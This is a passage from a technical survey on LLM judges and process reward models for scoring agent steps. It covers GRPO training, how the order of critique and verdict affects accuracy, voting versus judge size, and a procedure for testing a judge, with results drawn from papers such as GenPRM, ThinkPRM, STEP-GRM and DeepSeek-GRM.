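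The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several judgments of the same pair and compares each judgment's reward with the group's average. A right judgment gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1, so if six of eight judgments are right, the average is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. Training then makes the right judgments more likely, because they are 0.5 above the average, and the wrong ones less likely, because they are 1.5 below it. If all eight agree, every reward equals the average and the pair doesn't change the judge. The training set has about 420,000 pairs, some from existing preference data, some labelled by GPT-4o, and some made by pairing a right answer with a wrong one to the same question.

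They also trained a control, DirectJudge, from the same starting models and data, to name the better answer without reasoning first. The table compares DirectJudge with the reasoning judge on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences.

| Type of question | 7B, no reasoning | 7B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
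| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Overall | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

This is a cleaner test of deliberation than comparing GPT-4o with o1-mini. Deliberation helps a lot on reasoning questions, where the judge can check the work, but it helps little or hurts on the rest. Steps in mathematics and code probably resemble the reasoning questions, while a customer-service agent's choice of wording is closer to chat.

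The trained judge can also pick the best of many answers through a knockout tournament, which takes 31 comparisons for 32 answers per question. The 32B judge chose a correct answer 77.4% of the time on average across three sets of test questions, compared with 56.0% for GPT-4o.

Training also changed how the judge reasons. The researchers counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in its replies as signs of different kinds of reasoning. After training, signs of re-examining earlier points appeared in 63% of replies, up from 53%, and signs of comparing options rose from 85% to 90%. Signs of breaking the problem down, which the researchers interpreted as a tendency to solve the problem directly, fell from 17% to 8%. Keyword counts are crude evidence, but this shift is desirable if untrained reasoning models tend to solve the task instead of judging it.

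*Reward Reasoning Model* does not score individual steps. A developer could train the judge to compare two candidate next steps after the same prefix, but would first need to label which step in each training pair was better. For agents, that means running rollouts from both steps. The judge would also only rank the steps, without estimating the chance of success.

### Rewarding the final verdict on a trajectory

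*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* also uses GRPO, but rewards its judge for the verdict on a whole attempt. The paper gives a lower bound on the information, measured in bits, that the judge's deliberation must then contain about which steps are correct:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − S

U is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge deliberates. E depends on how often the judge's verdict is wrong, and S is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step's true label were known. Suppose half the attempts fail and the judge can't tell which ones before it deliberates, so U is 1 bit. If its verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, E is 0.47 bits. In mathematics S is close to zero, so the deliberation contains at least U − E − S ≈ 0.53 bits about the steps.

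That guarantee does not require the judge to find the wrong step. If the step labels determine whether the answer is correct, a wrong answer implies at least one wrong step, so a judge can satisfy the bound by solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, quickly got better at predicting outcomes during training, but its score for locating errors on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell. A reasoning model with the same architecture improved at both and kept its gains. The researchers recommend starting from a model that already reasons well and stopping training when its outcome accuracy levels off and its replies start getting shorter.

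S is larger with agents. An attempt can fail because the agent never took a necessary action, and then every step it did take may look fine. So the gains were smaller. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B gained 25 points of F1 on ProcessBench, but its first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%, still below the 52.0% that Fan and colleagues reported for Qwen3-30B with thinking and no training.

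Measurements of Qwen3-8B with thinking can vary considerably. Training raised its first-error accuracy from 41.5% to 46.0%, but Fan and colleagues measured 46.0% for the same model before any training. On GAIA, the two measurements of the untrained model differed by almost 10 points.

Rewarding the judge directly for matching the step labels had a larger effect. Fan and colleagues trained a judge with GRPO on 800 of their labelled trajectories, with step accuracy as the reward, and its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. A judge that marked every step correct would score 63%. However, the benchmark has five trajectories for every task, so unless the researchers kept each task's trajectories together when they split the data, the judge had already seen other attempts at many of the test tasks.

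## Deciding whether the judge should write a critique

Developers give three reasons for wanting a critique: writing it before the verdict may make the verdict more accurate, it may tell a person why the judge marked a step down, and the policy may be able to use it to fix its work. Each claim needs separate evidence. A language model writes from left to right, so a critique that comes after the verdict can't change the verdict, though it can still inform a person or the policy.

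### Testing the accuracy claim

To test the first claim, a developer needs three versions of one judge, with the same model, data and token budget. One gives only a verdict, one writes a critique before the verdict, and one, the control, writes the critique after the verdict. If the judge is prompted, the control should be about as accurate as the verdict-only version, and any gap comes from the changed instructions. If the judge is fine-tuned, the control shows whether training on critiques helps even when the judge decides before writing one.

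Matching the token budget is awkward because a bare verdict takes only one or two tokens. Sampling it many times adds nothing, since the average only approaches the probability that the developer can read directly. Sampling several critiques can add information, because each may notice something different. *IRPM* (2026), which trains judges to score single answers, writes the critique-first order as a product:

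p(critique, verdict) = p(critique) × p(verdict | critique)

The chance of a given verdict is therefore an average over all the critiques the judge might write. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the judge calls step 12 of the coding agent harmful 55% of the time when it writes nothing first. If it does write first, a critique that traces the wrong total back to pricing.py leads to "harmful" 95% of the time, and a critique that misses this does so 10% of the time. A judge that makes that connection in 80% of its critiques calls the step harmful 78% of the time. One that makes it in 30% does so only 36% of the time, which is worse than not writing. In this example, writing first helps a judge that makes the connection in more than about 53% of its critiques and hurts a weaker one.

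For judging steps, a developer can copy the setup of *ScalePRM*, which builds two kinds of training example from the same verification data. One has only a "correct" or "incorrect" label for each step, and the other also has a rationale before each label. Zhao and colleagues also compared their judge with and without its written analysis, but that comparison is more relevant to deciding how much compute to spend.

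### Three output orders compared

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared all three orders on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question has a rubric, and the judge checks each answer against one criterion at a time. The weighted share of criteria met is the reward for training a small policy with GRPO. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then grades the trained policy's answers.

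They trained two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and tested each on two medical and two scientific datasets. Putting the critique last gave the best score, or tied for it, in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The table shows each judge's average over the eight scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Verdict only | Critique first | Critique last |
|---|---|---|---|
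| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.9 | 34.1 | 35.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.0 | 35.2 | 35.3 |

With the 3B judge, putting the critique last won all eight comparisons, and putting it first gave the lowest average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate critique anchors its verdict, an explanation that fits the break-even calculation. But more than half of the gap between the two orders came from one policy's scores on the two scientific sets.

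With GPT-OSS-20B, the order of critique and verdict made almost no difference. It is a reasoning model, so if it deliberated before replying, it wrote something before the verdict in all three versions. In another check, with a 7B judge and a 7B policy, putting the critique last beat putting it first on three of four test sets but scored 3.5 points lower on the fourth, which made its average half a point lower.

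They also compared the verdicts directly with the majority vote of three stronger models. Writing the critique last was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. Compared with writing it first, this order recognised more of the criteria that an answer met but missed more of the failures. Writing the critique first therefore made the judges stricter, as R-PRM's training did.

In seven of eight settings, the critique also supported the verdict more often when it was written after the verdict. This is weak evidence that the critique explains the verdict, because a model that has already output "false" can simply generate a critique to match.

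Judgments with fewer tied rewards did not reliably train better policies. In all four settings where Zhang and colleagues counted ties, the 3B judge produced the fewest when it wrote the critique first, yet that order trained the worst policies on average. In one medical setting, GPT-OSS-20B gave tied rewards to 69% of answer pairs when it wrote only a verdict and 35% when it wrote a critique first, but the resulting policies scored 32.3 and 32.1, respectively, on the medical test set from the same source as the training questions. Developers choosing a judge for training should therefore compare trained policies as well as verdicts.

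### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A judge that guesses between two answers picks the better one half the time. It might choose the longer answer and then invent reasons for the choice. Training that rewards only the final verdict would reinforce those reasons whenever the verdict was correct.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* and proposed a remedy, STEP-GRM. Their judge lists criteria for the question, picks the better answer or calls a tie on each criterion, and then picks the better answer overall. They checked three versions against the written human reviews in HelpSteer3, a set of answer comparisons. A language model turned the reviews into reference evaluations and scored how well each version matched them.

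| Training | Final choice correct | Criteria match the human ones | Verdicts on matched criteria correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example evaluations | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Then rewarding only the final choice | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Then STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the final choice made that choice more accurate but the reasons worse. A developer who tracked only final accuracy would not have noticed that the reasons got worse.

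STEP-GRM supervises the criteria and the verdicts on them separately. For the verdicts, Chen and colleagues trained a second model, the probe, on 10,000 examples and then froze it. The probe sees the two answers and a single criterion, without the judge's other verdicts or its final choice, so it can't simply echo that choice. The judge's reward is

reward = 1.0 × final choice correct + 1.0 × share of criteria on which the probe agrees + 0.2 × format

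Suppose the judge writes four criteria, awards all four to answer A, and correctly chooses A. If the probe's verdicts are A, A, B and tie, the judge agrees with it on half the criteria and gets a reward of 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. A judgment with the same final choice that matches the probe on all four criteria gets 2.2. GRPO compares the two rewards and makes the second judgment more likely. If the reward depended only on the final choice, both judgments would get the same reward.

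To teach the judge to choose good criteria, the training process shows it a high-quality reference list and measures how this changes the probability of each token in the judge's evaluation. Training reinforces a token with a weight of 0.97 if its probability doubles and 0.03 if it halves. After training, the judge can choose such criteria without the reference list or this measurement.

The gain in the final verdict was modest. The 4B judge scored 79.7 with STEP-GRM and 78.3 with training on final choices alone, averaged over RewardBench and RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge attends to content rather than style. On HelpSteer3, verdicts on individual criteria improved by 11.5 points over training on final choices alone, but the final choice improved by only 1.8.

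The judge also did better with a trained 4B probe than with an untrained 32B probe, which gave a score of 78.9. For step judges, a small model that has learned to check one kind of claim may be more useful than a large general one.

### Learning from human critiques

Human critiques can also supervise a judge's reasons, but they are expensive. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) had 60,000 answer pairs with known preferences, but human critiques for only 12,000. Training a 4B judge simply to imitate those critiques lowered its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 62.9% to 61.4%, although the same training helped a 12B judge.

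Their method instead trains two helper models on the human critiques. One lists the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. The other labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that makes three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it omits both remaining points instead, it scores 6/8, or 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. Li and colleagues give the judge credit for this score only when its final choice is right, so that it can't earn rewards for polished critiques that lead to wrong choices.

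GRPO provides no training signal from a pair when every sampled judgment is wrong. In that case, the judge revises one of them using the list of key points and their labels, but not the right answer. If the revision reaches the right choice, it replaces the original.

The table shows average accuracy on the seven benchmarks.

| Judge | Before training | Rewarding only the final choice | EnGRICH |
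|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.9% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.3% |

Most of the gain on the 12B judge depended on extending supervision to pairs without human critiques. When Li and colleagues supervised critiques only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the average was 67.4%, no better than rewarding the final choice alone. It was 66.7% when they did not update the model that lists key points beyond its initial training, and 68.2% when they kept the guided revisions but gave no credit for critique quality.

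The critiques also improved, though not enough to rely on without checking them. When GPT-5.5 compared the critiques behind the 12B judge's correct choices with the human ones, 17% had substantially different core arguments, down from 26% when the reward ignored critique quality. Some of the differing critiques may be legitimate, since two people can prefer the same answer for different reasons.

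STEP-GRM and EnGRICH show that supervising the critique's text improves the verdict by 1 to 3 points over leaving it unsupervised. Neither includes a version of its judge that writes no critique, so they don't show whether a judge should write one.

### Critiques as advice to the policy

There is more direct evidence that critiques can help a policy revise its work. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had three small models rewrite their answers after reading a judge's critique. The table gives average scores on three sets of open-ended questions.

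| Policy | First answer | After critique by RISE-Judge-7B | After critique by CompassJudger-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.4 | 35.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 48.2 | 52.3 |
| InternLM3-8B | 58.6 | 56.9 | 59.5 |

The policy got a second try with both judges, so the difference between the judges must come from their critiques. The weaker judge's critiques made two of the three policies worse. In the September study, one round of feedback raised scores in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. However, the judge had seen the grading rubric when it chose which aspects of the answer to improve, so these gains probably overstate what a judge without the rubric would achieve.

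An agent can receive a critique in time to act on it. *AdaPRA* (2026) inserts the judge's feedback into a data-science agent's conversation mid-run. Each item describes a problem with measured numbers and suggests an action. The agent must either take the action or explain in one line why it doesn't apply yet. For the coding agent, feedback after step 12 could point out that the total was already wrong when it came out of pricing.py.

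Step values change once the agent reads critiques. The value after step 12 is 0.15 when the agent works alone, but it might be 0.60 if a critique then points to the right file. Rollouts without critiques would underestimate that value. If the judge compares values before and after the message, the next step will also appear to have a large positive advantage, even though the critique caused the gain. The developer should therefore run the rollouts with critiques on and record the value again after each message, so that the gain is not credited to the agent's next action.

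### Legibility or accuracy

Judges that output only a score can match or beat judges that write critiques, which suggests that critiques mainly add legibility. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) includes a score-only model with 0.6 billion parameters that gets 85.2 on RewardBench and 74.4 on RM-Bench, while STEP-GRM's 4B judge gets 85.3 and 74.0. The 8B score-only model gets 93.7 and 82.6, compared with STEP-GRM's 87.2 and 75.7. In the September study, order and critiques barely mattered with the stronger judge. Villuri and colleagues found that reading the verdict before the judge wrote any text, instead of after it had finished, changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. In STEP-GRM's baseline, the verdict improved while the reasons got worse, so the verdict can't have depended much on the reasons being right.

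Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Skywork models had different training data, and their developers mainly aimed to scale up that data. Villuri and colleagues told their judges to answer with a single character, so most had little opportunity to benefit from writing.

The evidence that a critique improves accuracy comes from judges that reason before deciding. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.82 times the compute, whereas adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and used 8.16 times the compute. *Reward Reasoning Model* also found a large gain from thinking, though mainly on reasoning questions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges contradicted themselves more often when they had to decide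 without explaining first, although a few of the strongest were stable or slightly better on difficult comparisons.

These cases mostly involve different kinds of judgment. Writing a critique helps most when the judge can check the work, and it may lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict. The accuracy gains also come mainly from long deliberation, while judges in the September study wrote a brief justification. A developer shouldn't expect a two-sentence critique to have the same effect as thousands of tokens of reasoning.

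The claim that the critique explains the verdict is the weakest of the three. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) altered labels in a summarisation task and found that judges often rationalised in response. It covered only that task and reported no confidence intervals, but STEP-GRM's results point the same way. A critique may still be useful because it identifies something the reader can check, even if it doesn't accurately record how the judge decided.

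### What carries over to steps

Most of these experiments judged whole answers, which differ from single steps in several ways. Many steps in mathematics and code can be checked, which favours writing a critique before scoring. Results from ThinkPRM (Khalifa and colleagues) and R-PRM (She and colleagues) also suggest that writing first helps. However, neither comparison with a classifier isolates the effect of the critique, because ThinkPRM started from a reasoning model and trained on different examples, and R-PRM averaged ten analyses per step. On agent trajectories, REFLECT found mixed effects from asking the judge to reason in writing first.

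The problem of right verdicts with wrong reasons does carry over, since in *Counsel* the judges' flags on agent steps were more reliable than their critiques. STEP-GRM's probe should be easy to adapt, because a step critique consists of small claims that a second model can check one at a time. For step 12, one claim might be that the total was wrong before it reached invoice.py. The probe would get the prefix, the step and that claim, but not the judge's verdict.

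ThinkPRM's scores bunch near 0 and 1 after it writes a critique, which also complicates estimating step value. A probability given without a critique may preserve more of the difference between a slightly harmful step and a disastrous one. In the September study's beam search test, the judge read a partial answer and estimated, without explanation, the probability that the same policy would finish it well, which is almost exactly step value.

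With Qwen3-30B as this judge, the largest search raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on medical questions from 52.2 for a single attempt to 66.0. On scientific questions the score went from 55.1 to 54.8, so the search did not help. Zhang and colleagues did not try the same search with a critique, so the result shows only that a judge can be useful for step value without writing one.

A reasonable starting point for a coding agent is a reasoning model that deliberates freely, then gives a probability followed by a short critique. The deliberation can improve the probability, and the critique gives a person or the agent something to act on. With a small judge that doesn't deliberate, the developer should test verdicts alone and verdicts followed by critiques before assuming that writing the critique first helps. If no one reads the critiques of most steps, the judge can write them only for steps it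 marks as harmful. The developer should still check some of these by hand, since a correct flag on step 12 is little use to an agent if the critique points it to another wrong file.

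## Choosing how much compute to spend on one judgment

A developer can use more compute to get a better judgment by choosing a larger judge, letting the judge write more before its verdict, or sampling several judgments and combining them by voting. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the judge's size and to the number of tokens it writes. Seven votes therefore take about seven times as much compute to generate as one, although the judge needs to read the task and the prefix only once. Votes can be generated in parallel, so adding more barely increases the wait, whereas letting the judge write longer does increase it.

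### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a judge labels each step as harmful or not and is right 70% of the time. If three votes are independent, the majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78%. In general, for an odd number of votes n and an accuracy p,

chance that the majority is right = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

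where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of n. The table compares independent votes with two cases in which the judge makes some mistakes consistently. A single vote is right 70% of the time in every column.

| Votes | All votes independent | Same verdict every time on 60% of steps | Usually wrong on 40% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 73% | 72% |
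| 5 | 84% | 75% | 72% |
| 7 | 87% | 77% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 82% | 60% |

In the middle case, all votes agree on 60% of steps, whether they are right or wrong. Extra votes don't help on those steps, which contribute 0.6 × 70%, or 42 percentage points, to accuracy. On the other 40% of steps the votes are independent, and seven of them contribute 0.4 × 87%, or 35 points, for a total of 77%. Unlimited votes could raise that second part only to 40 points, and the total to 82%.

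In the last column, the judge is right 90% of the time on most steps but 40% of the time on the rest. Voting makes the judge's more likely verdict the final one more often, so it improves accuracy on most steps but reduces it on those the judge usually gets wrong. Overall accuracy peaks at three votes and, with enough votes, falls below that of a single vote.

Votes share errors because they come from the same model and prompt. If the judge tends to overlook that the wrong total reached invoice.py from pricing.py, it will probably do so in most of seven votes on step 12. Asking different questions can help more than repeating one. In tests by Kwok and colleagues, averaging three criteria improved accuracy about as much as averaging 16 evaluations.

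A developer can check for shared errors without labels by measuring how often a judge's votes are unanimous. Seven independent votes that are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous on only 8% of steps, compared with 63% in the middle column. If a judge of roughly this accuracy is unanimous on most steps, more votes will add little.

The same limit applies to a judge that estimates step value as a number. Suppose each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the judge also overrates the agent by 0.10 at every step. Averaging nine estimates cuts the random error to 0.05 but doesn't change the overestimate. When the developer subtracts neighbouring values to get an advantage, the overestimate cancels but the random error grows, from 0.15 to 0.21 with one estimate per step and from 0.05 to 0.07 with nine. Averaging can therefore be more useful for advantages than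 for probabilities of success, provided that the judge's consistent error is similar at neighbouring steps. It would not be if the judge missed the mistake at step 12.

### Analysis, code and votes in GenPRM

In April 2025, Zhao and colleagues measured several ways of using more compute to judge each step. They designed their relative progress labels to train the judge, which writes an analysis of the step and then Python code to check it. A program runs the code and adds the output to the judge's text, and the judge then answers yes or no. To vote, they sample eight judgments and average the probabilities of "yes".

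In one case, a solution wrongly replaced cos 86° with sin 2°. The judge's analysis accepted the substitution, but the output of its own code showed that the two values were not equal, and the judge began to revise its assessment. A coding agent's judge could similarly run a test instead of only reading about it, if the developer gives it a copy of the environment.

The next table shows how much each component contributed to the 7B judge's average F1 on ProcessBench.

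| What the judge writes before its verdict | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code, without running it | 64.2 |
| Code, with the output | 69.6 |
| Analysis | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code, without running it | 79.9 |
| Analysis and code, with the output | 80.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the written analysis. Writing and running code as well gained 1.7 points over a judge trained to write only an analysis. All the judges that write an analysis used eight votes, so the 20-point gap between the top and bottom rows includes the benefit of voting. A single judgment with analysis and code scored 75.2, which suggests that about 15 points came from writing and 5 from the extra votes.

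This comparison is better evidence that writing before the verdict helps than the earlier comparisons with classifiers, because both judges learned from the same labelled solutions. It may still be unfair to the judge that writes nothing, since the GenPRM models started out as reasoning models, already trained to work through a problem before answering.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the judge in three sizes.

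| Judge | F1 with one judgment | F1 with eight votes |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM, 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 61.9 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a 72B classifier | 78.3 | |

With eight votes, the 1.5B judge overtook GPT-4o and the 7B judge overtook the 72B classifier. But moving from 1.5B to 7B gained 18 points for about five times the compute, while eight votes from the 1.5B judge gained only 6. Above 7B, voting helped more than size. Moving from 7B to 32B gained 2.4 points for more than four times the compute, while eight votes from the 7B judge gained 5.3. A developer should therefore first find a large enough judge and then consider voting.

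A small judge that outperforms a large one does not necessarily use less compute. On problems from the MATH dataset, the 7B GenPRM generates about 345 tokens per step and 2,771 per solution, so eight votes take around 22,000 tokens. The 72B classifier is about ten times as large, but it reads the solution once and generates no text. If the problem and solution together take 1,000 tokens, GenPRM with eight votes does about twice as much arithmetic, though it fits on much cheaper hardware.

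Voting helped most on hard problems. The 7B judge gained 2.3 points on the grade-school problems and 7.0 on Omni-MATH. With eight votes on Omni-MATH, it located more errors (70.0%, up from 63.5%) and passed more sound solutions (85.1%, up from 77.4%). The training methods described earlier tended to improve one of these and worsen the other.

Going from one judgment to eight votes lowered the 1.5B judge's F1 on the grade-school problems from 52.8 to 51.3. The share of errors it located fell from 37.0% to 34.8%, while the share of sound solutions it passed rose from 92.7% to 97.4%. This matches the prediction in the last column of the voting table for a judge that usually misses an error.

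### Rechecking and voting in ThinkPRM

Developers can make a judge deliberate longer. Khalifa and colleagues let their judge finish its critique, then appended a phrase such as "Let me double check" to make it continue. They did this for up to four rounds of thinking, with a new phrase each time, because reusing a phrase made the judge repeat its previous round.

On 200 solutions from the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, the fine-tuned judge ThinkPRM-14B made better use of extra tokens than the same model without fine-tuning, whose F1 dropped after about 16,000 tokens. ThinkPRM led the untuned model by 7.2 points at the same token budget, and it beat the classifier judge by 15. The untuned model already tended to loop and reopen questions it had settled, so forcing it to continue may have given it more chances to abandon a correct verdict. Before raising a judge's token limit, a developer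 should check that accuracy is still rising at the current one.

Voting also helped ThinkPRM. In guided beam search, averaging four critiques from the 1.5B judge raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. When the 14B judge chose among complete solutions, four critiques were better than one, but eight were hardly better than four.

Khalifa and colleagues then compared the two methods at an equal token budget, testing two or four separate critiques against the same number of rounds of rechecking. The results were close, with a slight advantage for separate critiques in some cases. The test used only 100 problems, so a gap of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Separate critiques still have the practical advantages of finishing sooner and being independent of each other, whereas a judge that rechecks its work has its earlier verdict in context and may repeat it.

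### Votes on whole answers

Two studies tested voting over a wider range, using judges that score whole answers instead of steps. In one, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B judge that writes its own criteria for each question, critiques the answers and scores each one from 1 to 10. They vote by adding up each answer's scores from several judgments, which also breaks ties.

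A separately trained 27B classifier acts as a filter by predicting whether a given judgment is correct. With the filter, only the half of the judgments rated more likely to be correct counts. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of answer comparisons.

| Judge | 1 judgment | 8 votes | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge built on the same 27B model | 67.0% | 67.6% | |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
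| DeepSeek-GRM with the filter | | 72.0% | 72.8% |

Increasing the votes from 8 to 32 added only 0.4 points. The gain from voting is also smaller than the table suggests, because the single judgments there use random sampling. When DeepSeek-GRM always chose the most likely next token, one judgment scored 69.9%, so 8 votes gained 0.7 points over it and 32 gained 1.1. A developer who measures the benefit of voting should use a single judgment made this way as the baseline.

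The filter helped more than the extra votes. A majority vote is wrong when most of the judgments share a mistake, but a filter can sometimes pick out the few without it. Keeping the best 8 of 32 judgments worked about as well as keeping 16, but keeping only the best one lowered the score to 71.5%.

Liu and colleagues also compared taking more votes with using a larger judge. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27B judge did about as well as one judgment from a 671B judge trained in the same way. The larger model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so the 32 votes probably took more compute. DeepSeek-R1, which deliberates at length, did worse than a fine-tuned 236B judge on a sample of 300 comparisons. This fits the earlier finding that deliberation helps mainly on reasoning questions.

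*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026) tested how well judges rank about seven answers to the same request by how closely they follow the request's instructions. It measured agreement with human rankings by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The judges either checked each instruction separately or compared whole answers in pairs.

| Setting | Qwen3-32B, each instruction | Qwen3-32B, whole answers | GLM-4.6, each instruction | GLM-4.6, whole answers |
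|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, one judgment | 0.253 | 0.106 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Thinking on, one judgment | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| 3 votes | 0.298 | 0.147 | 0.460 | 0.297 |
| 5 votes | 0.296 | 0.165 | 0.484 | 0.302 |
| 7 votes | 0.298 | 0.163 | 0.484 | 0.304 |
| 9 votes | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.480 | 0.293 |

Switching thinking off lowered agreement in all four columns, most when GLM-4.6 checked each instruction. Nearly all the gain from voting came from the first five votes, though Wen and colleagues conclude that voting stops helping after seven. All four scores fell slightly at nine votes, which could be noise.

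Even with voting, the weaker judges scored far below better ones. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609 with one judgment per instruction, and people reached 0.755. The weaker judges mostly failed by overlooking violations, and a judge that usually overlooks a violation will still overlook it after a vote. Using a larger model helped more than voting, with Qwen3-8B scoring 0.230 on the same test and Qwen3-32B scoring 0.285.

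### Judging against generating

Tokens used for judging could instead go toward more attempts by the policy. Khalifa and colleagues compare ways of choosing among the same number of attempts, but they don't count the tokens the judge writes. Their judge typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per solution. If an attempt takes 500 tokens, judging it uses as many tokens as 2 to 10 more attempts.

The gains from judging look smaller once compute is taken into account. R-PRM, for example, needed ten analyses of every step to beat a simple vote among the same eight attempts by 1.6 points. The same tokens would have been enough to generate many more attempts, although more attempts might not have closed the gap.

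An invented example shows when each option is better. Suppose an attempt and a judgment each use one unit of compute, and 32 units are available. The judge correctly classifies 85% of good attempts and 85% of bad ones, and the system picks at random among the attempts the judge passes. The table gives the chance that the chosen attempt is right, for a hard task on which the policy succeeds 10% of the time and an easier one on which it succeeds 60% of the time.

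| How the 32 units are spent | Hard task | Easier task |
|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts, most common answer, all wrong answers different | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| 32 attempts, most common answer, all wrong answers the same | Nearly 0% | 87% |
| 16 attempts, one judgment each | 38% | 89% |
| 8 attempts, three independent votes each | 46% | 96% |
| 8 attempts, three votes each, same verdict every time on 60% of attempts | 38% | 92% |

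Taking the most common answer is hard to beat when wrong attempts disagree with one another. It fails when the policy keeps making the same mistake, and a developer cannot use it when attempts have no short answer to compare. Two correct patches for the same bug, for example, may have no line in common. In those cases, a developer can spend compute on more attempts or on more careful judging. On the hard task, judging each of eight attempts three times beats judging each of 16 attempts once if the votes are independent, but does no better if the votes share errors on 60% of attempts.

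For agents, judging a finished trajectory once usually takes much less time and compute than making another attempt, because an attempt at a coding task includes running tools and tests, and the policy rereads its history at every step. Judging each step of a 40-step trajectory separately can take as much as a new attempt.

More attempts can also do harm if the judge is poor. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse this in a simple model in which every answer is a number and the judge prefers answers close to its own target:

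score = −(answer − judge's target)²

Suppose the true answer is 10 and the policy's answers average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so a single answer has an average squared error of 4. If the system always takes the highest-scoring answer, with enough attempts its pick will be very close to the judge's target. If the target is 11, the squared error falls towards 1. If the target is 13, the error rises towards 9, and taking the first answer would have been better. If the target is exactly right, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of attempts, so doubling the attempts cuts it to a quarter.

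Halder and Pehlevan also consider picking an attempt at random, with a preference for higher scores, which limits the damage from a bad judge. The better the judge, the stronger this preference should be. They tested their predictions on grade-school mathematics problems, with two small models writing answers and two 7B models judging them, and accuracy again fell beyond a certain number of attempts. Adding up the scores of attempts that share an answer, as Khalifa and colleagues did on the MATH problems, gives similar protection, because one overrated attempt is less likely to decide the answer.

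The budget can also be used to revise an attempt. Zhao and colleagues gave their 7B judge's critiques to two small policies, which rewrote their solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 49.8% after one round, 50.7% after two and 51.5% after three. When the policies criticised their own work instead, accuracy never rose above 46.3%. Extra rounds were therefore worthwhile only when the judge was better than the policy at finding mistakes, and most of the gain came from the first round.

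To decide whether to spend compute on judging or generating, a developer can run several attempts at tasks with known results and measure how often the judge picks a successful attempt and how often at least one attempt succeeds. If the gap between these two rates is large, the developer should try a better judge or a few votes, but otherwise the compute is better spent on the policy. In the GAIA test by Fan and colleagues, better judging could have raised the best result from 64% to at most 77%, and the remaining 23 points required more attempts or a stronger policy.

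## Testing a judge before relying on it

A developer can measure how often a judge picks a successful attempt using only final results, but this doesn't show whether the judge's step scores are good, because a judge can choose well among finished attempts by reading only the last step. A developer who wants to prune partial attempts or reward single actions therefore needs to test the step scores separately. Published accuracies can't replace this test, because they come from other policies and tasks and mostly measure step correctness rather than step value.

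### A test procedure

1. Collect trajectories from the policy that the judge will score, on tasks that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails. When a task is too easy, hardly any step changes the chance of success, and the judge has nothing to find.
2. Label the steps with the quantity that the judge should estimate. Keep these tasks out of the judge's training data.
3. Work out what a judge that guesses would score.
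4. Estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any judge could get given the noise in the labels.
5. Report results for successful and failed trajectories separately.

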